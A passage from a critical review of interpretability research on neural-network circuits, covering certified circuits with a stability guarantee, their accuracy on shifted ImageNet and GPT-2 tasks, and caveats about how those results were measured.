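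The source of the OOD accuracies is unclear. The main text describes training on three domains and testing on the fourth, but according to a footnote, the accuracies come from the repository of an existing benchmark. If they do, the circuits and the accuracies come from different training runs.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that averaging over more domains makes the ranking by alignment more reliable. But to conclude that this ranking matches OOD accuracy, they assume that networks with higher OOD accuracy have higher average alignment, which is the relationship in question. They acknowledge that they have checked this assumption only by experiment.

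A small circuit can also imitate a model well enough to help predict its individual errors. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour into fewer connections. The margin between the possible answers, computed by the resulting circuit, ranked the original model's errors with a median AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an equally small circuit from the model without this training. This doesn't provide a new warning of mistakes, because the original model's own margin defines the errors and would therefore rank them perfectly.

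### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Circuits are often unstable. Replacing a few of the example images can change which components a discovery method selects. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a procedure that works with any discovery method:

1. Collect examples of a concept, such as 50 ImageNet photographs of crocodiles.
2. Make 1,000 random subsets, deleting each image with probability p (0.6 for ImageNet).
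3. Run the discovery method on every subset.
4. Keep a component if there is strong statistical evidence that more than a share τ of such subsets would select it (0.95 for ImageNet). Leave out components with a less decisive vote.

With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude components with a decisive vote stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the set of examples, where

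r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

For ImageNet, log 0.55 / log 0.6 is 1.17, so r is 1 and the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 images. For some language tasks, r is as high as 59 out of 100 prompts. The procedure achieves this by deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves only about one prompt per run on average.

The guarantee covers changes to the set of examples used to find the circuit, but not the classifier's accuracy, a new training run or changes to an image's pixels.

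Anani and colleagues measured a circuit's accuracy by setting all other components to zero. The table shows results for circuits found in a ResNet-101 using ordinary ImageNet images. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them, and OOD-CV shows objects in unusual poses, places and weather.

| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
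|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet, blurred | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Anani and colleagues tested each certified circuit only on images of its own class, so the circuits' 94% accuracy can't be compared directly with the whole network's 7%. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile images. To use these circuits on a new photograph, someone would have to know what it showed in order to choose the right circuit, and the whole network isn't given this information. Testing the crocodile circuit on photographs of other animals would show how much of its accuracy comes from recognising crocodiles.

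The scores are also somewhat inflated because Anani and colleagues report each circuit type at the size that gave the highest accuracy on each test set. The advantage over ordinary circuits also depends on the architecture, and was at most about two points for a vision transformer.

On a difficult version of the repeated-name task with distracting clauses, GPT-2 Small was 79% accurate, an ordinary circuit 85% and a certified circuit 91%. The correct name varied between prompts, so a circuit couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer. Removing components may therefore have made the model more robust on this task. But the researchers chose the circuit's size and certification settings by accuracy on the same 100 shifted prompts, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new prompts.

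For images, the stronger evidence is about the explanations. When Anani and colleagues searched for the circuits again using shifted images, certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than ordinary circuits did. Two random circuits that each contain a share K of the components have an expected overlap of about K/(2 − K), so smaller circuits overlap less by chance. Certified circuits are never larger than the ordinary ones they come from, so their greater overlap is more convincing. The exception was ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely for both types. Its images show objects outside ImageNet's categories, so there was no shared concept to find again.

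These circuits are smaller and more stable explanations of how the network represents a concept, but they may explain its decisions less completely. For digital watches, the certified circuit kept channels that respond to watch faces and left out many that respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard the omitted channels as spurious. But the whole network still contains them, and if it uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful explanation of its decisions should include that shortcut.
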